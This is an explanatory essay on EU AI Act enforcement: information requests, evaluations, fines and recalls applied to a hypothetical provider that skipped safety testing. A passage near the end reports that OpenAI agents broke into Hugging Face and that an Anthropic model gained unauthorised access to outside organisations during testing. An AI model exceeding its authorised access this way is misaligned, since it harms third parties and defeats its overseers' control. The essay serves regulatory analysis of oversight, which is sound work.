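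It is also unclear what happens if Velmora breaks a binding commitment. The European Commission's July 2026 implementing regulation lets it reopen proceedings it had closed. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but its list of grounds doesn't include binding commitments. Velmora could argue that it offered the commitment and nobody requested it. The Commission could reply that its regulation refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", which suggests that it regards such commitments as requested measures. EU competition law, by contrast, expressly allows fines for breaking binding commitments. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its commitment to offer Windows users a choice of browsers.

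Ordinary commitments under the Code matter when the Commission sets a fine. Article 101(1) requires it to consider commitments made in codes of practice as well as those made under Article 93(3). This requirement affects only the amount of the fine, so the Commission must still establish an infringement first.

The article doesn't specify whether such commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission has indicated it may treat commitments implemented in line with a code as a mitigating factor, which is reasonable for a signatory that kept most of its promises and made an honest mistake. It would make less sense for Velmora, which stopped its tests early to meet a launch date. If signing always lowered the fine, a provider could sign the Code to reduce any future fine and then ignore it. The Commission could avoid this by giving credit only for the commitments Velmora kept, and by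 considering whether a breach was deliberate when it assesses how serious the infringement was.

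## How the AI Office can check and sanction a provider

Suppose that in October 2027 a tester hired by Velmora tells the AI Office that the company tested its access limit for only 200 of the 300 hours its Framework requires, and released the model anyway. Without this tip, the Office might not have found out, because it relies on the provider to write an honest Model Report. The tester can use a whistleblower tool that the European Commission launched in August 2026. The Commission also launched a complaint channel that month for companies that build products on other firms' models.

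The Office would probably start by talking to Velmora. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as a preferred first step and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Digital Omnibus left the main formal powers (Articles 91 to 93) unchanged.

### Alerts and information requests

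An investigation can begin with a warning from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. Its rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority, which would be 31 votes if all 60 members took part.

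The experts don't routinely receive providers' Frameworks, so an alert is more likely to start from public evidence, such as a security researcher showing that Velmora's model can break into a network by itself. That would be a reason to doubt that the model is below Tier 3. The Office can also act without an alert, as it would in response to the tester's tip.

The Office would next request information. *Article 91* of the Act allows the European Commission to ask for the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The Office could ask Velmora for the testers' time records, all 50 transcripts from the day-long hacking tasks, the scores from half-trained versions of the model, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. From these,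 the Office could work out what Velmora knew when it set or changed a criterion, which the changelog doesn't have to record.

Requesting information that a provider has already filed can be useful, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider for answering with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If Velmora replied that it had completed 300 hours when it had completed only 200, the Commission could fine it for the false answer. The Commission would not have to prove that 200 hours were too few to mitigate the risk, which is the hardest part of showing that a broken criterion amounts to an infringement.

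Mondaq reports that a new Article 75a lets the AI Office search a company's offices and interview its staff about AI systems the company builds on its own model. Officials could apparently use these powers to investigate Velmora's chatbot, but to check the risk tiers of the underlying model they would have to send written information requests, which don't allow searches or interviews.

### Testing the model

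The Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this either to assess compliance when the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. A provider that answers every request fully may therefore avoid a compliance evaluation, but could still face one for systemic risk.

The European Commission's procedural regulation makes this power stronger than the AI Act alone suggests. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If a Velmora engineer can switch off the filters,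 the Office's testers can demand the same access. They need it to check which tier the model is in.

The Commission can also require a provider to disable logging of an evaluation where necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If logging stayed on, Velmora could read the Office's test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

An evaluation by the Office could show that a model belongs in a higher tier. For example, a model that completes the simulated network attack 5% of the time would probably fail all ten of Velmora's runs and stay out of Tier 3. If the Office made 100 runs, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Velmora might object that its Framework specifies only ten runs. The Office could answer that criminals won't stop after ten attempts, and that a test which usually misses a Tier 3 model needs a larger safety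 margin.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can raise concerns about the experts' independence. This is sensible, but it could shrink the pool of candidates, since many people who know how to test these models learned by testing them for providers.

### Restricting or recalling a model

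If the Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. The Commission needs a prior evaluation to request mitigation, but not to request a restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask Velmora to take its model off the market without testing it, but requires a test before the Commission can ask for a better filter. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was "necessary and appropriate", which would be hard if a filter would have been enough.

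For Velmora, a restriction would make more sense than a recall. The Commission could ask Velmora to suspend the advanced cyber functions until testers had completed the 300 hours. Customers who use the model to write code or summarise documents would notice little change.

A provider has procedural rights before this happens. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to appeal. It must give the provider at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect, unless the case is too urgent to allow this. The Velmora model would probably stay on sale during that time.

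### How large the fine could be

If a provider was at fault, the Commission can fine it for infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a requested measure. The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

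| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Velmora has a turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million, or about 11 days of sales. The maximum is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million, so a company with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover.

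Whether a €600 million fine would deter Velmora depends on what it gains by breaking its rule. The missing 100 hours would take one tester two and a half working weeks. If the model brings in €5 billion a year, launching that much earlier would bring in about €240 million in sales. The fine would outweigh this only if Velmora thought its chance of paying in full was above 40%. This overstates the gain, because sales are not profit and Velmora could hire more testers to finish sooner. But withdrawing the model for just over six weeks would cost Velmora €600 million in sales, so a restriction may worry a large provider more than a fine.

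Before it can impose the fine, the Commission has to send Velmora its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Velmora can also ask to see the documents behind the findings, though some may be open only to its outside lawyers and experts.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, so for a release on 1 September 2027 it would have until September 2032. An information request restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Velmora could challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the Court could increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

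### A reviewer's checklist

An official who opens Velmora's filings could start with six questions:

| Question | Where to look | Velmora's first model |
|---|---|---|
| Was the criterion on file before the results? | Filing date of the Framework; dates of all tests | Yes for the full evaluations: filed by 5 April, tests began on 3 May. Ask about earlier tests. |
| Does the changelog show the criterion moving? | Every version of the Framework; the task list | No: Velmora rejected the manager's proposal. Check that it used the same 50 tasks throughout. |
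| Does the margin appear in the calculation? | The working behind each number | Partly: the hacking and vetting results have one, but the 1% chance of an attack per group does not. |
| Do the samples support the score? | Transcripts of the 50 tasks | Not yet known: five random samples are too few. |
| Has a stated voiding condition occurred? | Vetting records; new runs of the network attack | Not yet known: look for groups that applied more than once. |
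| Did the provider do what the tier required? | Testers' time records; the security review | No, if the tester's tip is right. |

The official can answer the questions about dates and changes in an afternoon. Providers file their Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission says ensures the integrity and authenticity of submissions. Velmora therefore couldn't secretly replace its March Framework with a more favourable one.

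The question about samples takes longer to answer because someone with hacking experience has to read the transcripts. They might find that the model solved a task by copying an answer left on the test computer, which would make the score too high, or that it failed several tasks only because it ran out of time, which would make the score too low. A score that is too low is more worrying because it could put a dangerous model in a lower tier.

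A bad answer is a reason to investigate but does not prove an infringement, since Velmora might, for example, have changed a criterion to make it stricter. Good answers don't prove compliance either, because the rule itself may be too lax.

### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first enforcement actions under the Act. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests covered safety and security, as well as copyright.

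Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety requests and about 20 received the copyright ones. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out external evaluations.

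Sources disagree about the date of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. His date is more credible, because his firm represents AI providers in dealings with the Office and 29 August was a Saturday. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had also already quoted Virkkunen on 26 August as saying that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mondaq may have used the date of her LinkedIn post about the requests, which she wrote on the weekend of 29 August.

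Accounts also differ on whether companies had to reply. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information", and Regnier also used the word "simple", while Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system that the Office supervises directly. For models, Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple and binding requests. Under that article, the provider "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't. The requests were therefore binding despite their title, though a company that ignored one might argue that the title had misled it.

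According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. No public description of the requests mentions risk tiers or acceptance criteria. The answers could still help the Office check a provider's tiers and criteria, since outside evaluators can find abilities the provider missed and monitoring can reveal that a safeguard has failed. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55, and these may have covered the acceptance criteria.

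Little public information is available about what followed. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission's spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that links the requests to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It isn't clear whether these requests were the August ones or new ones.

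Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that they happened during testing, while many of the Act's duties concern models on the market. The Code also covers development and internal use, but breaching it is not in itself grounds for a fine.

The companies' replies are not public, and no public report up to early December 2026 mentions an evaluation under Article 92, formal proceedings or a fine. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies can therefore say yet how strictly the Commission will treat a provider's own criteria. The lack of reported action doesn't mean that the Commission has lost interest, because three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind.

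### Obstacles to enforcement

**Staff and expertise.** The Office may have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If ten companies each release four models a year, and four people need six weeks to review each Model Report properly, the reviews take roughly 960 working weeks a year. At 44 weeks per person, that requires about 22 full-time staff, not counting those needed to test models and respond to incidents.

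The Office can get help from the scientific panel and outside evaluators, and it has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also use the quick questions in the checklist to decide which reports need a full review. A model that has just reached a new tier deserves more attention than a cheaper version of an old one. These measures make the shortage manageable for routine work, but several serious incidents in the same month could still overwhelm the Office.

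The Model Report is due only at release, so the first customers may be using the model before an official has started reading the report. A late objection does little good if customers have already downloaded the weights.

The AI Office already had Velmora's Framework by April 2027 and could have asked over the summer how the safeguards were progressing. In urgent cases, the Commission can also block a model.

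Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, a more ambitious solution that Martino Lena mentions. An official working at Velmora in August would have known that the testers stopped at 200 hours, and could have objected before the launch. But Articles 91 and 92 provide for information and access to models, not for officials based permanently in the provider's office, so the EU would probably need either the companies' consent or a change in the law. Officials who spend years in the same laboratory might also become reluctant to criticise their colleagues there. Rotating them would help, but some of the knowledge they had gained would be lost.

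**Unpublished filings.** Academics and journalists rarely see the filings, so they can't check them for the Office. Providers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If Velmora published the exact limits of its vetting, criminals would learn how to get past it.

Insiders can partly make up for the lack of public scrutiny. Hired testers and employees can use the whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can file a complaint if the model doesn't behave as the provider told them it would. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

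Larger providers may also be slow to cooperate. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official complained in March 2026, before the enforcement powers applied, that these providers had been hesitant to share information. The threat of a fine should make refusals rarer, but companies can still send thousands of pages that don't answer the question.

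**Tiers that the Office can't compare.** Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make providers' choices easier to compare. The regulator would own it, and it would list the points in a model's life cycle where a provider has to make a value judgement. Providers would place each of their decisions in the taxonomy and explain the principle behind it. The Office could then see which companies regularly choose differently from the rest, and ask them why.

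In one of her examples, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals in capability tests as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. This choice can decide a model's tier. Suppose Velmora's model solved 6 of the 50 tasks and refused another 5. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 12%, which is below the 20% line for Tier 2 if Velmora ignores its safety margin. Counting them as successes gives 22%, which is above the line. Under the taxonomy, both companies would have to report in the same place how they treat refusals.

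The taxonomy would make it easier to find such choices, but it wouldn't make the scores comparable. Velmora's 50 tasks might be much harder than the rival's, so a 20% threshold could mean different things at each company. The Office could check by running both models on the same tasks under Article 92, using the taxonomy to decide which differences are worth testing.

Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* warns that the new powers could worsen their already tense relationship with the Commission. Political pressure is unlikely to make the Commission give up on fines altogether, because it has fined American technology companies before. In July 2026, according to etailment, it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on large online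 platforms.

A recall would be harder politically, because European hospitals, banks and public offices increasingly rely on these models. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models faster so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Until Europe has them, the Commission may hesitate to withdraw a model that Europeans use every day, even if the provider has broken the rules. The Commission could more easily suspend only the dangerous functions, as it could with Velmora's hacking tools, and it should ask providers early on whether they can switch those functions off separately.
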